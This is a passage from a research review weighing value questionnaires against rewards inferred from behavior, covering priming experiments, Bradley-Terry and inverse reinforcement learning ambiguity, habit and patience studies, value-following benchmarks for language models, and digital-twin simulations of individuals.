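Experiments can test more directly whether values cause behavior. In 2009, Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues ran five experiments with British students, reported in *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values*. The first used Rokeach's method of making people dissatisfied with their own priorities. Students came to rate the targeted values and similar ones as more important, and opposing values as less important. The researchers cite earlier experiments in which this method also changed behavior, but people who have just learned that they fall short of an ideal may change their behavior to feel better about themselves, not because their values have changed.

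The other four experiments used priming, which brings an idea to mind before a task, for example by having people unscramble sentences that contain related words. In one, 58 students received a leaky pen and sticky crayons, with cleaning wipes nearby. The researchers scored how early each student cleaned up or asked for a new pen, from 1 (never) to 4 (during the first task). Students primed with security averaged 3.21, those primed with self-direction 2.30, and a control group 2.84. The two primed groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the control group. In a similar experiment on curiosity, with 60 students, the primed groups again differed significantly from each other but not from the control group.

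The last experiment, based on data from 107 students, produced much larger effects. Students primed with achievement found more words in a puzzle, and those primed with benevolence volunteered more time for unpaid research. The two groups differed in volunteering by nearly two standard deviations. *Priming Behavior* (Dai, 2023) combined 351 studies of priming and found an average effect of 0.37 standard deviations, which held up after adjustments for bias. The volunteering difference is about five times that average, which is suspiciously large for a few minutes of sorting words.

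Psychologists have also failed to replicate several well-known priming results with large samples. *Two pre-registered priming studies to unpackage value and behavior correlations* is more relevant here because it tests values in particular and the researchers registered their plans in advance. They tried several established priming methods on a large online sample and a sample of the general population. Priming had no strong or consistent effect on either values or behavior, but people's values still correlated with their choices. The researchers warn against inferring from such correlations that values cause behavior.

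That result is more informative about priming than about values. If a word puzzle fails to make security more prominent in someone's mind, the experiment can't show what would happen if it did. Some evidence also suggests that priming works mainly on people who already hold the value. In *Subliminal influence on generosity*, a prosocial prime increased donations to charity by about 10 to 17 percent among people who scored high on universalism. This fits Schwartz's view that a value affects behavior when it is important to the person and relevant to the situation. But the result is for one subgroup, and some participants could recognize primes that were meant to be hidden.

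The best evidence that values cause behavior therefore comes from the findings on children and from Elster and Ron's experiment, in which inducing values affected environmental behavior in loose contexts. This evidence makes some influence likely, but it is too limited to estimate how much values influence an adult facing an unfamiliar decision.

### How well researchers have tested each kind of transfer

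Researchers have tested values on new occasions more thoroughly than in other kinds of new situations. Values are fairly stable over time, and the Swiss children's values predicted their behavior months later. But the children were in the same kind of setting throughout, and a teacher who remembered their behavior from the previous term might have predicted it just as well.

There is much less evidence about new domains. The broadest comes from Skimina and colleagues' survey of everyday behavior, which Lönnqvist and Ilmarinen compared with voting. The researchers took the survey's 209 activities from an existing list, regardless of whether values should matter for them, and measured 703 people's values and activities two weeks apart. Only four values had a clear pattern of related behavior: independent thought, stimulation, tradition and protecting nature. Six had weak patterns, and the researchers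 could discern none for the other nine.

This was partly because the list included few activities from work or school, where people pursue achievement, and none that involved cooperating or arguing with others, where benevolence and tolerance should matter. But the researchers looked for what the ten activities that correlated most with each value had in common, which makes finding a pattern more likely. If none of the 209 activities were related to a value, the largest correlation in a sample of 703 people would typically be about .11 by chance, and all the correlations for tolerance were below .14.

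None of these researchers learned a rule in one domain and tested it in another. They could, for example, have estimated the weight of each value from people's donations to charity, then used those weights to predict how the same people invest their savings. Relating values to behavior separately in each domain is an easier test, because the weights can differ between domains. An assistant in a new situation has no data for estimating new weights.

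Researchers have compared cultures more often, and the comparisons show that rules don't always transfer. Ponizovskiy and colleagues describe an earlier study in which religiosity was associated with tradition and conformity in countries where church and state were on good terms. Where church and state were in conflict, religious people put less emphasis on conservation values and more on universalism. Attending the same kind of service fitted the established order in the first group of countries, but could be a way of opposing the state in the second. A developer could make the system more accurate by collecting data on behavior in each country, but that would give up part of the advantage that the defenders claim for values.

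## How well rewards inferred from behavior predict

Value scores predict single acts poorly, and a rule for using them that works in one country may fail in another. These are reasons to prefer rewards inferred from behavior only if those rewards do better on the same tests.

### Turning choices into rewards

Developers who train chatbots on people's comparisons usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every option a reward and assumes that people choose the option with the higher reward more often, but not always. If *d* is the reward of option A minus the reward of option B, then

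probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*))

Equal rewards give 50 percent. A difference of 1 gives 73 percent, and a difference of 3 gives 95 percent.

Suppose Grace could cycle to work or take the train on four days, and she cycled on three. If *p* is her probability of cycling, the probability of those four choices is *p*³(1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* is 3/4. For the model to give 3/4, the reward for cycling must be higher than the reward for the train by ln(3), or about 1.10. On three other days her bicycle was broken, and she took the train twice and the car once. By the same method, the reward for the train is higher than the reward for the car by ln(2), or about 0.69. If we set the reward for the car at 0, the train gets 0.69 and the bicycle 1.79.

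The model can now predict a choice that Grace has never faced, between the bicycle and the car. Their rewards differ by 1.79, so the predicted chance that she cycles is 6 in 7, or 86 percent. Seven choices are too few to make this prediction reliable. If she had cycled on all four days, the best-fitting difference would be infinite, so developers usually add a penalty for large rewards.

Only the differences between rewards affect the predictions, so adding 10 to all three rewards would leave every prediction the same. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore describes a reward model as a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measure. Comparing different people's rewards is as risky as comparing their value scores, because the model treats consistency as strength of preference. If Grace's neighbor gets only 0.9 for cycling, he may like it less than she does, or he may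 like it just as much but choose less consistently.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that pooling many people's comparisons, as chatbot developers typically do, produces a compromise score that depends on who the raters were and which comparisons they made, rather than a neutral "human preference". If Grace always cycles and her neighbor always drives, a pooled model gives both options the same reward and predicts that each person has a 50% chance of cycling. Fitting a separate reward for each person avoids this but leaves far less data to fit each one.

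### Why behavior doesn't settle the reward

Grace's three rewards cover only the bicycle, the train and the car. To predict whether she would pay extra for green electricity, a system needs to know why she cycles. She might want to protect nature, save money or get some exercise. All three motives could produce the same choices on her commute, but they imply different choices about electricity. Watching her commute for another year won't show which motive she has if the greenest way to travel is always also the cheapest and most active.

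In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) studied the general version of this problem, which is to infer a reward function from a series of observed actions. They described all the reward functions that make a given pattern of behavior optimal. These always include useless ones. For example, if every outcome is worth zero, nothing Grace does can be a mistake, so that reward function fits her behavior perfectly.

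Choices with delayed consequences add another kind of ambiguity. Suppose two students each toss a coin to decide whether to go to a party. One doesn't care about parties either way. The other gets 10 points of enjoyment from the party but loses 20 points a week later, when she has fallen behind with her work. If she counts next week's points at half their value, the party is worth 10 − 0.5 × 20 = 0 to her, so she is indifferent too. Nobody could tell these students apart by watching them decide about parties. But a system that planned for them and counted next week's points at 90 percent of their value would keep the second student at home, because it would calculate the party's value to her as 10 − 0.9 × 20 = −8.

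This can happen with any reward function. We can add a bonus for reaching a situation without changing what the person does, if we later subtract the bonus plus just enough to cancel the discount for the delay. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), no amount of data removes this ambiguity, at least under the standard model of noisy choice in one fixed environment.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a more basic problem. People make systematic mistakes, but everything so far assumes that they choose what they want apart from random mistakes. A system therefore has to infer both a person's reward function, *R*, and their planner, *p*, which turns rewards into actions, when it can observe only the resulting behavior, *p*(*R*).

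Imagine a man who always orders chocolate ice cream. At least three pairs of planner and reward explain this:

| What he wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| Chocolate | He picks what he wants most |
| Anything but chocolate | He picks what he wants least |
| Nothing in particular | He always does the same thing |

The pair in the second row comes from putting a minus sign in front of both the reward and the planner in the first. The two minus signs cancel, so both pairs produce the same behavior. This works for any person and any amount of data. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the system already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so watching the person more would teach it nothing new.

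Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, doesn't resolve this ambiguity. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing both adds almost nothing to the program, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the true one. The pair in the third row may be simpler still, because it needs only a list of what the man does, while a realistic account of a person has to include their goals and their many biases. A system that prefers the simplest explanation could therefore choose the wrong pair.

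They conclude that the system needs some "normative assumptions" about what counts as a mistake, which nobody can derive from behavior alone. People seem to share many of these assumptions already, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. We have no trouble concluding, for example, that the man likes chocolate. The result undermines the idea that behavior is an objective record of what people want, though it doesn't make reward inference hopeless.

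Questionnaires also need an assumption. If a woman says a portrait of a security-minded person is very much like her, we have to assume she understood it and answered more or less honestly. That seems easier to accept than a complete model of how she makes decisions, although people can misjudge or flatter themselves.

### When the model of choice is wrong

No model of human choice is fully accurate, so it matters how much a small error in the model distorts the rewards inferred with it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied the three models that researchers use most. One assumes that people always act optimally, and the other two allow for random mistakes. The first tolerates no errors and the other two tolerate some, but none of the three tolerates even a slight error about how much people discount the future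 or how their actions affect the world.

The party example shows why. Suppose the system assumes that the second student counts next week's points at 51 percent instead of 50. With 10 points of enjoyment and 20 points of cost, the party appears worth −0.2, which hardly matters. But her coin tosses would fit 1,000 points of enjoyment and 2,000 of cost just as well, and then the same error makes the party appear worth −20. On Skalse and Abate's scale, where 1 is the greatest possible distance between two reward functions, an arbitrarily small error in the discount rate can lead to a distance of about 0.5. They note that two reward functions this far apart are nearly unrelated.

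This problem is worse with real people, who don't discount future rewards at a constant rate. Psychologists have found that people are especially impatient for immediate rewards, and the standard models leave this out.

Another of Skalse and Abate's results gives defenders of measured values some support, because it means that inferred rewards share the weakness of value scores in unfamiliar situations. Even if the model of choice is exactly right, the inferred reward can be too ambiguous to guarantee good behavior in a new environment. In the original environment, the two models that allow for random mistakes leave little ambiguity.

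These are worst-case results, though, and Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also show that a tiny error in the model of choice can ruin the inferred reward, but their proof uses a hypothetical person whose behavior differs from the model at exactly the actions in the dataset, which is unlikely with real people. Under milder conditions, the expected squared error in the reward is at most a constant times the error in the model, so a better model of people puts a tighter limit on how wrong the reward can be. The main condition rules out certain reversals, such as someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla switching to vanilla when chocolate gets better. Many common biases satisfy this condition, but Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates it.

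Hong and colleagues tested the idea with a computer game in which players land a spacecraft on a pad. Ten people played it, and many crashed because they misjudged gravity. As the researchers changed their model of the player from an ideal one to one that played more like these people, the inferred reward became steadily more accurate.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. The only unknown part of the reward was the horizontal position of the landing pad, a single number. Hong and colleagues also assumed that the data determined a unique reward, which sets aside the ambiguity that Skalse and Abate studied, so the two papers are compatible. A slightly wrong model of choice is probably tolerable if developers already know roughly what people want and need to estimate a few numbers, but it may not be if they have to discover what people want from scratch.

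In simulations, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021, *Human irrationality*) found that using the wrong model of a person harmed reward inference much more than the person's biases did. When the system modeled a bias correctly, the bias sometimes made the reward easier to infer.

Richer data can also narrow the set of possible rewards. Skalse and Abate cite work by Cao and colleagues showing that observing behavior in several environments reduces the ambiguity. For example, Grace's motives would be much clearer if she moved to a city where the train was free. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) shows that researchers can learn from several imperfect people at once, as long as they specify in advance how far from optimal each one might be. Armstrong and Mindermann say this kind of assumption is unavoidable.

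Inferring rewards from behavior works well in at least one large application. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how Google used 110 million trips to infer how travelers choose routes, trading off factors such as traffic, distance, hills and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 percent. But this is close to an ideal case for inferring rewards. Drivers make similar choices often, the map shows the alternatives, and it's safe to assume that nearly all drivers prefer a faster trip, other things being equal.

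Economists also use inferred preferences to predict the effects of untried policies. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. Gillingham and colleagues inferred car owners' preferences from their behavior under the high tax, then used those preferences to simulate what the owners would do under a lower one. This simulation illustrates what the method is for, but it doesn't show that the predictions were correct.

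### Choices in surveys and behavior in life

Economists and psychologists have long inferred people's preferences from small sets of choices, and have checked how well the results predict everyday behavior. One of the most thorough checks is Bartels, Li and Bharti's *How Well Do Laboratory-Derived Estimates of Time Preference Predict Real-World Behaviors?* (2023). It measured patience with 12 choices between a smaller amount of money sooner and a larger amount later, such as $504 now or $524 in a month, and $816 now or $5,440 in a year. Each person's score was the number of times they chose to wait.

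The 1,308 American participants also reported on 36 behaviors, from saving for the future to flossing, and repeated everything about four and a half months later. The researchers chose these behaviors because all have delayed consequences, so patience should have predicted them better than most things do.

Patience was significantly related to 20 of the 36 behaviors, but the median correlation was only .07. At that correlation, patience would correctly predict whether someone is in the upper or lower half on a behavior 52 percent of the time. The highest correlation was .31, for paying off a credit card in full. Bartels and colleagues compared patience with 15 other predictors, including age, personality traits and financial literacy, and it ranked in the middle. Age and a questionnaire on impulsiveness each predicted the behaviors better than patience did.

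The median correlation of .07 is far below the correlations of .31 to .48 between eight narrow values and the behaviors that researchers matched to them. But the comparison isn't fair, because some of the 36 behaviors, such as drinking coffee, are only loosely related to patience. Patience predicted behavior better when Bartels and colleagues combined related behaviors into indices. It correlated at .27 with the financial index and at about .15 with the indices of health and personal prudence. The financial correlation was probably the highest because the choices used to measure patience were also about money. So inferred preferences, like values, seem to predict behavior best when it is closely related to what researchers measured.

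Bartels and colleagues asked 55 researchers who study patience to guess the correlations between patience and various behaviors, and their average guess was .11. The researchers judged fairly well which correlations would be larger, but they tended to overestimate the correlations overall, especially for behaviors that turned out to be unrelated to patience.

The choices were also less stable than questionnaire answers. Between the two surveys, patience scores correlated at .70, compared with .86 to .90 for the five personality traits. With a more sophisticated method, which adapts the choices to each person and fits two numbers to their answers, the correlation was only .63 for each number. Risk tolerance, measured by asking people to pick one lottery from a set, correlated at .37. Part of the difference is that the personality questionnaire had 44 items and the lottery task had one.

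Other large studies have had similar results. In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (2017), Frey and colleagues gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of risk-taking. Some were questions about how much risk people take, and others were tasks in which they gambled for real money. The two kinds of measure correlated only weakly. The questionnaire answers shared a general factor, which was related to risky activities such as smoking and was stable over six months in the 109 people who returned.

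Research on self-control gives similar results. Enkavi and colleagues found in 2019 that questionnaires about self-control had high retest reliability and that behavioral tasks did not, both in earlier studies and in their own data. In the same year, Eisenberg and colleagues reported that the tasks and questionnaires were barely related. The questionnaires modestly predicted outcomes in people's lives and the tasks mostly did not, but the outcomes were self-reported, which gives questionnaires an advantage.

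Economic games, in which people divide or contribute money, have the same problem. In *On the External Validity of Social Preference Games* (2019), Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez compared people's behavior in several games with the same people's behavior outside them. Behavior in the games explained social behavior in the field poorly, and it explained the social behavior participants remembered no better. The Cardiff students whose sharing was unrelated to their everyday helping were therefore not unusual.

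All these results count against the simple belief that actions reveal more about people than words do. But a dozen choices about money are weaker evidence than an AI company could use. An assistant that has worked with someone for years would have a record of thousands of real choices, made in the situations where the person needs help.

### Past behavior in the same domain

The best predictor of a behavior is often the same behavior in the past, and the survey by Bartels and colleagues lets us compare the two approaches directly. Because they asked about the 36 behaviors twice, their retest correlations show how well a person's first report predicts the second:

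| Behavior | Correlation with patience | Correct half | Correlation with the same behavior 4.5 months apart | Correct half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying off a credit card in full | .31 | 60% | .86 | 83% |
| Saving a high share of income | .15 | 55% | .76 | 77% |
| Flossing | .11 | 54% | .82 | 81% |
| Arriving on time for meetings | .03 | 51% | .66 | 73% |
| Actively exercising | −.01 | 50% | .71 | 75% |

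Across all 36 behaviors, the median correlation between the two reports was about .75. Some of the correlations are inflated because a few items, such as having tattoos or a degree, concern facts that rarely change. People also answered identical questions both times, so any tendency to exaggerate would have made their answers more consistent. Even so, past behavior is a much better predictor than patience, and none of the value-behavior correlations in the earlier studies comes close to .75.

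In *Effects of Habit and Intention on Behavior*, Hagger, Hamilton and colleagues (2023) combined 267 studies and found that habits and intentions each predicted behavior independently. Habits also accounted for part of the link between past and future behavior, which helps explain why the past is such a good guide. A habit here is a frequent action that people do automatically when they encounter a familiar cue, like putting on a seat belt after getting into a car. Habits predicted behavior better when the action was simple and people had plenty of opportunity to repeat it.

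Habit questionnaires that ask how often people perform the behavior predicted it more strongly, presumably because they were partly measuring past behavior again. More important for alignment, people's intentions added information that their habits didn't contain, so a system that only watches its users would miss something it could learn by asking.

Hagger and colleagues also describe a 1998 meta-analysis by Ouellette and Wood that separated behaviors by how regular they were. Past behavior predicted things people do regularly in a stable setting, such as attending class, better than it predicted occasional behavior such as voting or giving blood, where intentions mattered more. People are more likely to ask an assistant for advice about a decision they rarely face than about a routine one.

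Past behavior is also hard to beat as a predictor because anything that influenced a person's behavior before can influence it again, a point Hagger and colleagues take from the psychologist Icek Ajzen. Grace's record of cycling reflects her concern for nature, but also her income, the hill near her house and her husband's need for the car. A value score measures only her concern for nature. If her circumstances stay the same, the record will usually predict her commute better than any account of her motives.

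That strength becomes a weakness once her circumstances change, because the record doesn't show which of these causes mattered. Rawat and Rust distinguish between imitation, in which a model learns what people do, and reward inference, in which it learns what they are trying to achieve. The figures of .66 to .86 in the table are evidence for imitation. They don't show that a system could infer from someone's flossing what they would do about a pension, and the results for patience suggest that it would struggle. Much of the case for relying on behavior comes from how well plain records predict, but the hope of handling new situations depends on inferred rewards, for which the evidence is much weaker.

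### Whether AI models learn the value behind a choice

Language models might do better than the statistical methods above, because they know a great deal about people's reasons before they see any choices. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models use that knowledge. In the paper's example, a patient always chooses doctors who take time to explain the options, and these doctors all happen to specialize in family medicine. An assistant that understands the patient would recommend any doctor who explains things well, but one that has learned the wrong lesson would recommend only family doctors.

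The benchmark deliberately recreates this coincidence. It gives a model up to 40 choices that one user made between two AI agents. For example, the user might always prefer an agent that avoids harm and writes formally over one that promotes justice and writes informally. The model then has to predict a choice in which the researchers have swapped the styles, so that the agent that avoids harm now writes informally. If the model predicts that the user will still choose that agent, it has followed the value rather than the writing style.

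Across nine models and more than 100,000 answers, the models followed the value only 30 percent of the time, and all nine were below 50 percent. Showing them more examples made no difference, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the rate to 25 percent, apparently because their reasoning often mentioned the surface features. Telling them outright to follow the underlying value raised the rate only to 33 percent. The rate also varied by value, from a high of 51 percent for tradition to much lower rates for honesty and keeping promises.

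These results are weaker evidence against the models than they may seem, because the value and the style matched perfectly in the examples. Both explained the user's choices equally well, just as nature and money both explained Grace's. A person who always picks formal agents may really like formality, and there was no real user whose next choice could prove a model wrong. Ashkinaze and colleagues checked their materials with human participants, who predicted the expected choice in 91 percent of cases. But those participants were first told which value the user preferred, so we don't know how well people would do on the test that the models took.

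The benchmark is better understood as a measure of which explanation models default to when the data can't show what drove a choice. The nine models mostly defaulted to style. That is worrying for an assistant that acts on its own, because style often coincides with other possible reasons for real choices, though rarely so perfectly. The models, which include GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are also well behind today's. Ashkinaze and colleagues only showed them examples in a prompt and did not train a reward model.

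Newer models are still worse at extending a preference than at remembering one. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) tested whether models could apply a user's stated preference to a new case with a similar underlying reason. They generally scored lower on these cases than on the original preferences. Reminding them to consider the user's preferences helped a lot. With the reminder, several models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored higher on the new cases than they had on the original preferences without it. Some of the difficulty seems to be that models don't use preferences they are able to apply.

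Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained models on people's comparisons of answers. For each of 49 values, they collected 4,000 pairs in which one answer clearly fitted the value better, and trained four models separately on each set. In new scenarios where two values conflicted, training consistently moved the models toward the intended value. So models can learn a value from comparisons and apply it in unfamiliar cases, at least if developers select comparisons in which the value is easy to see. Ordinary records of a user's choices aren't sorted this way.

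Training on one value also changed how models treated the others. Liu and colleagues tried to predict these side effects from the similarity of the values' written descriptions, but the predictions correlated with the actual effects at only .05. Comparing the models' internal activity when they applied each value gave a correlation of .45, out of a best possible result of about .89. A developer who trains a model to be more respectful of tradition therefore can't rely on the descriptions of the other values to tell which of them will also shift.

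Another approach is to limit in advance the reasons that a reward model can use to explain choices. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, note that a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State probably wanted small classes, not a name that comes earlier in the alphabet. A standard Bradley-Terry model has no built-in information about which reasons are plausible. In this study, it describes each option with 4,096 numbers, any of which might explain the choice. The researchers had a language model generate possible reasons for choices in a given area and condense them into ten dimensions, such as tradition and privacy for moral dilemmas, or humor and suspense for films. They then restricted the reward model to these ten.

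They tested this on about 150 people choosing between responses to moral dilemmas and about 150 choosing between films. Each person made 20 choices, and the model predicted each one from the other 19. Using the ten named dimensions improved accuracy by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films, compared with ten random dimensions. That's a substantial gain from so little data, but random dimensions are a weak baseline. The ten dimensions along which the options varied most, left unnamed, predicted film choices just as well as the named ones and dilemma choices somewhat worse. Much of the benefit may come from ignoring irrelevant differences between options, and less from knowing people's reasons.

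Another advantage of named dimensions is that people can correct them. In other groups, participants saw the model's inferences after each choice and could reject or adjust them. Rejecting wrong inferences improved accuracy by a further 4.5 points for dilemmas. It made no significant difference for films, but participants still clearly preferred the profiles that included their corrections. Users may therefore tell a developer that a new profile describes them well even when it predicts their choices no better than the old one.

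## Value descriptions and records of choices compared directly

So far, the figures for values and for past behavior have mostly come from different studies, with different people and different outcomes. It would be fairer to give a model each kind of information about the same person separately and have it predict the same answers. Several recent studies do something close to this, though none uses exactly the two sources that matter for alignment.

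### Past ratings compressed into a written profile

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, used datasets of judgments on which reasonable people disagree, such as whether a comment is toxic. They split each person's ratings into two parts. One language model, the encoder, turned the first part into a value profile, here a short written summary with entries like "High tolerance for offensive language". A second model, the decoder, then predicted the ratings in the other part.

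The decoder made its predictions using the written profile, the first part of the ratings as demonstrations, demographic facts, or no information about the person. The researchers trained a separate version for each case and tested each version on people who were not in its training data.

They scored each version by its average surprise at the actual ratings, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it had given them. The information in a description is the amount by which surprise falls compared with knowing nothing about the person. Suppose each rating is a yes or a no, and the decoder always gives the same probability to the correct one:

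| What the decoder knows | Probability it gives the actual rating | Surprise (bits) | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 50% | 1.00 | |
| Written profile | 70% | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Past ratings | 80% | 0.32 | 0.68 |

In this invented case, the profile preserves 0.49/0.68, or about 72 percent, of the information in the ratings.

On the four large datasets, past ratings generally contained the most information, followed by written profiles and then demographics. Profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best encoder, preserved more than 70 percent of the information in the ratings on all four. The main exception to this order was a survey of political opinions, where demographics, which included party and ideology, contained more information than the profiles. The "raters" in one of the four datasets are individual values, rights and duties, each with its own set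 of moral judgments, rather than people.

Ratings beat profiles, but this was close to guaranteed because the encoder wrote each profile from those same ratings. The profile couldn't contain anything about the person that was missing from the ratings, so it could have won only if a summary had been easier for the decoder to use. People answering a questionnaire may report things about themselves that their ratings don't show, so we can't conclude from this result that a questionnaire would lose to a record of choices.

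However, the 70 percent figure probably overstates how well value questionnaires would do. An encoder that has read someone's ratings of offensive comments can write an entry as narrow as "Profanity tolerance", which is nearly a description of the ratings. Questionnaire scores for security and benevolence are much less closely related to the task. The encoder may also infer the wrong values, since several values can explain the same ratings, just as they can explain the same choices in reward inference.

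For toxicity and political opinions, sorting people into eight types worked roughly as well as giving each person their own profile. Sorting them into two types preserved 60 percent of the information for toxicity and 51 percent for political opinions, so much of what the profiles captured was apparently one broad leaning, such as how sensitive someone is to offensive language.

These results all concern ratings, and the decoder was trained on other people's ratings of the same kind. The study doesn't test whether a profile helps in an unfamiliar domain or predicts how people behave. Written profiles do have the advantage that users can read and correct them.

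### Stated preferences and past selections

*DRACULA* (2026) measured which suggested actions real users selected for AI agents that carry out long research tasks. GPT-4.1 based its suggestions either on users' own descriptions of how they wanted such an agent to behave or on records of their earlier queries and selections. Users selected 74 percent of the suggestions based on their descriptions and 86 percent of those based on their records.

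This is good evidence that records of choices predict better than value descriptions when the new choices resemble the old ones. But the descriptions were about research agents, not people's general values, so both the descriptions and the records came from the same domain as the choices GPT-4.1 had to predict.

In *AI and My Values* (2026), participants compared two charts of their 19 Schwartz values without knowing which was which. One came from the questionnaire, and the other was inferred by a language model from casual conversations with them. Seventy-five percent thought the questionnaire chart represented them better. The model did worse on values that had never come up in conversation, but one participant realized from its chart that she had misread some of the questions.

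A questionnaire can cover parts of a person's life that a record of their choices misses. But the film study by Wojtowicz and colleagues showed that people can prefer a description of themselves even when it predicts their choices no better.

### When style competes with values

A value profile helps only if the model applies it. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models do this, using 18 value profiles based on real respondents to the World Values Survey. It combined each profile with 16 sets of style preferences, such as for short or warm answers. Six models then had to pick which of two answers a user would prefer. Two were trained reward models, and four were language models acting as judges.

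The best model was right 42 percent of the time with no information about the user, and about 75 percent of the time with the full profile of about 200 statements about values and four about style. Accuracy was above 99 percent when the models saw only the statements relevant to the question. That last figure is high partly because Ghate and colleagues kept only the examples that GPT-4.1 had answered correctly under those conditions. Still, the gap of about 25 points suggests that the models had trouble finding the relevant statements among 200. A developer might get better results by picking out the relevant values first.

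In some pairs, one answer matched the user's values and the other matched their preferred style. When the instructions didn't specify which mattered more, all six models chose the answer that matched the style more often, by an average of 33 percentage points. The bias remained when the models saw only four statements of each kind, so it wasn't just because the relevant value was hard to find among the profile's 200 statements.

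The models in the *Deep Value Benchmark* also favored style, but they had to infer the user's values from ambiguous choices, whereas here the profile included them. It's less clear here that the models were wrong, though, because someone who likes short answers might prefer a short answer they mildly disagree with to a long one they endorse. Ghate and colleagues constructed their users and defined the correct answers by rule, so there were no real people's choices to check this against. The models they tested, which include GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are also well behind today's.

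Reward models have similar trouble with records of choices. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found that simply adding a user's past interactions to the prompt made reward models less accurate than giving them no history. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that reward models don't effectively use a user's past comparisons in the prompt, and proposes training the model further on those comparisons instead. Comparing value profiles with records therefore partly tests how well the model uses each format.

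### Simulations of individuals

Researchers have also given language models far more information about each person and prompted them to answer new questions as that person would. They call such a model a digital twin.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, covering their life stories and their views on society. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion poll, and played five economic games for real money. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted the survey answers and game choices from different kinds of information. Game errors run from 0 to 1, so lower is better:

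| Basis of the prediction | Survey answers matched | Average error in games |
|---|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer, or its average choice in the games | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.29 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| The same person's answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

Data from interviews and surveys greatly improved predictions of other survey answers but did not improve predictions of what people did with money. People's own choices two weeks later matched their original choices more closely than any of the simulations did. Park and colleagues attribute the failure to the simulations' tendency to choose too rationally. They also suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how those values affect behavior when money or reputation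 is at stake.

This result gives alignment researchers reason to be cautious about studies that use survey answers as the outcome. In those studies, a verbal description of a person may seem to be a good guide to them because the outcome is also verbal. But the games involved only five decisions in an artificial setting, and earlier research found that behavior in such games is a poor guide to behavior in everyday life.

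Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions about their personality, abilities, economic preferences and other matters. They then gave GPT-4.1 mini most of each person's answers and had it predict the rest, which came from 16 experiments on biases in judgment and 40 purchase decisions. The model's predictions were 71.7 percent accurate. When people answered the same questions again, their new answers matched their earlier ones with 81.7 percent accuracy, so the model was about 88 percent as accurate as people's own repeated answers.

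That ratio overstates how well the model predicts people, because the measure gives partial credit for near misses and random guessing scores 59.2 percent. The model covered (71.7 − 59.2)/(81.7 − 59.2), or about 56 percent, of the distance between guessing and people's own consistency. With a short summary of each person instead of the full record, the model scored 68.0 percent, keeping about 70 percent of its gain over guessing.

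Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited the same people back for 19 new studies. The 164 outcomes included how willing they were to share a news article and how likely they were to apply for a job. This is a harder test, because the studies covered many topics and included newly designed experiments:

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers | Correct half |
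|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.4% | .08 | 53% |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | .15 | 55% |
| Answers to about 500 questions | 74.8% | .20 | 56% |

The last column applies the earlier formula for how often a predictor places someone in the correct half. Measured by accuracy, having hundreds of a person's answers was no better than having 14 demographic facts, and barely better than having no information about the person. Accuracy is high in every row because an answer near the average is close to most people's answers. The correlations show that the full record added a little information about individuals. Its correlation of .20 is no higher than those between single values and behavior, even though the record contains far more information.

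Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, explain how a simulation can look realistic and still fail in this way. If we randomly shuffled simulated answers among the people they represented, every average would stay the same, but we could no longer learn anything about a particular person from the answers. In their tests, digital twins could reproduce average results while providing little information about which people differed from the average. Newer models and richer information improved some measures of performance but didn't reliably fix this.

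Giving a model someone's questionnaire scores doesn't guarantee that it will predict that person's answers either. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) gave models real people's Big Five profiles and had the models answer questionnaires as those people. Many models' answers stayed close to the population average or to the models' own defaults. GPT-4 did better, but only on some traits. Developers who give a model someone's value scores should check that its predictions differ between users.

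### Which answers to give the model

More information generally helps when the new questions resemble the old ones. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) built twins of 500 members of a long-running German panel and predicted their answers to 183 other questions from the same panel. Accuracy rose with the number of past answers, but the gains shrank once the model had the most informative three quarters of them. All three models tested predicted better from the full set of original answers than from a written summary of that set.

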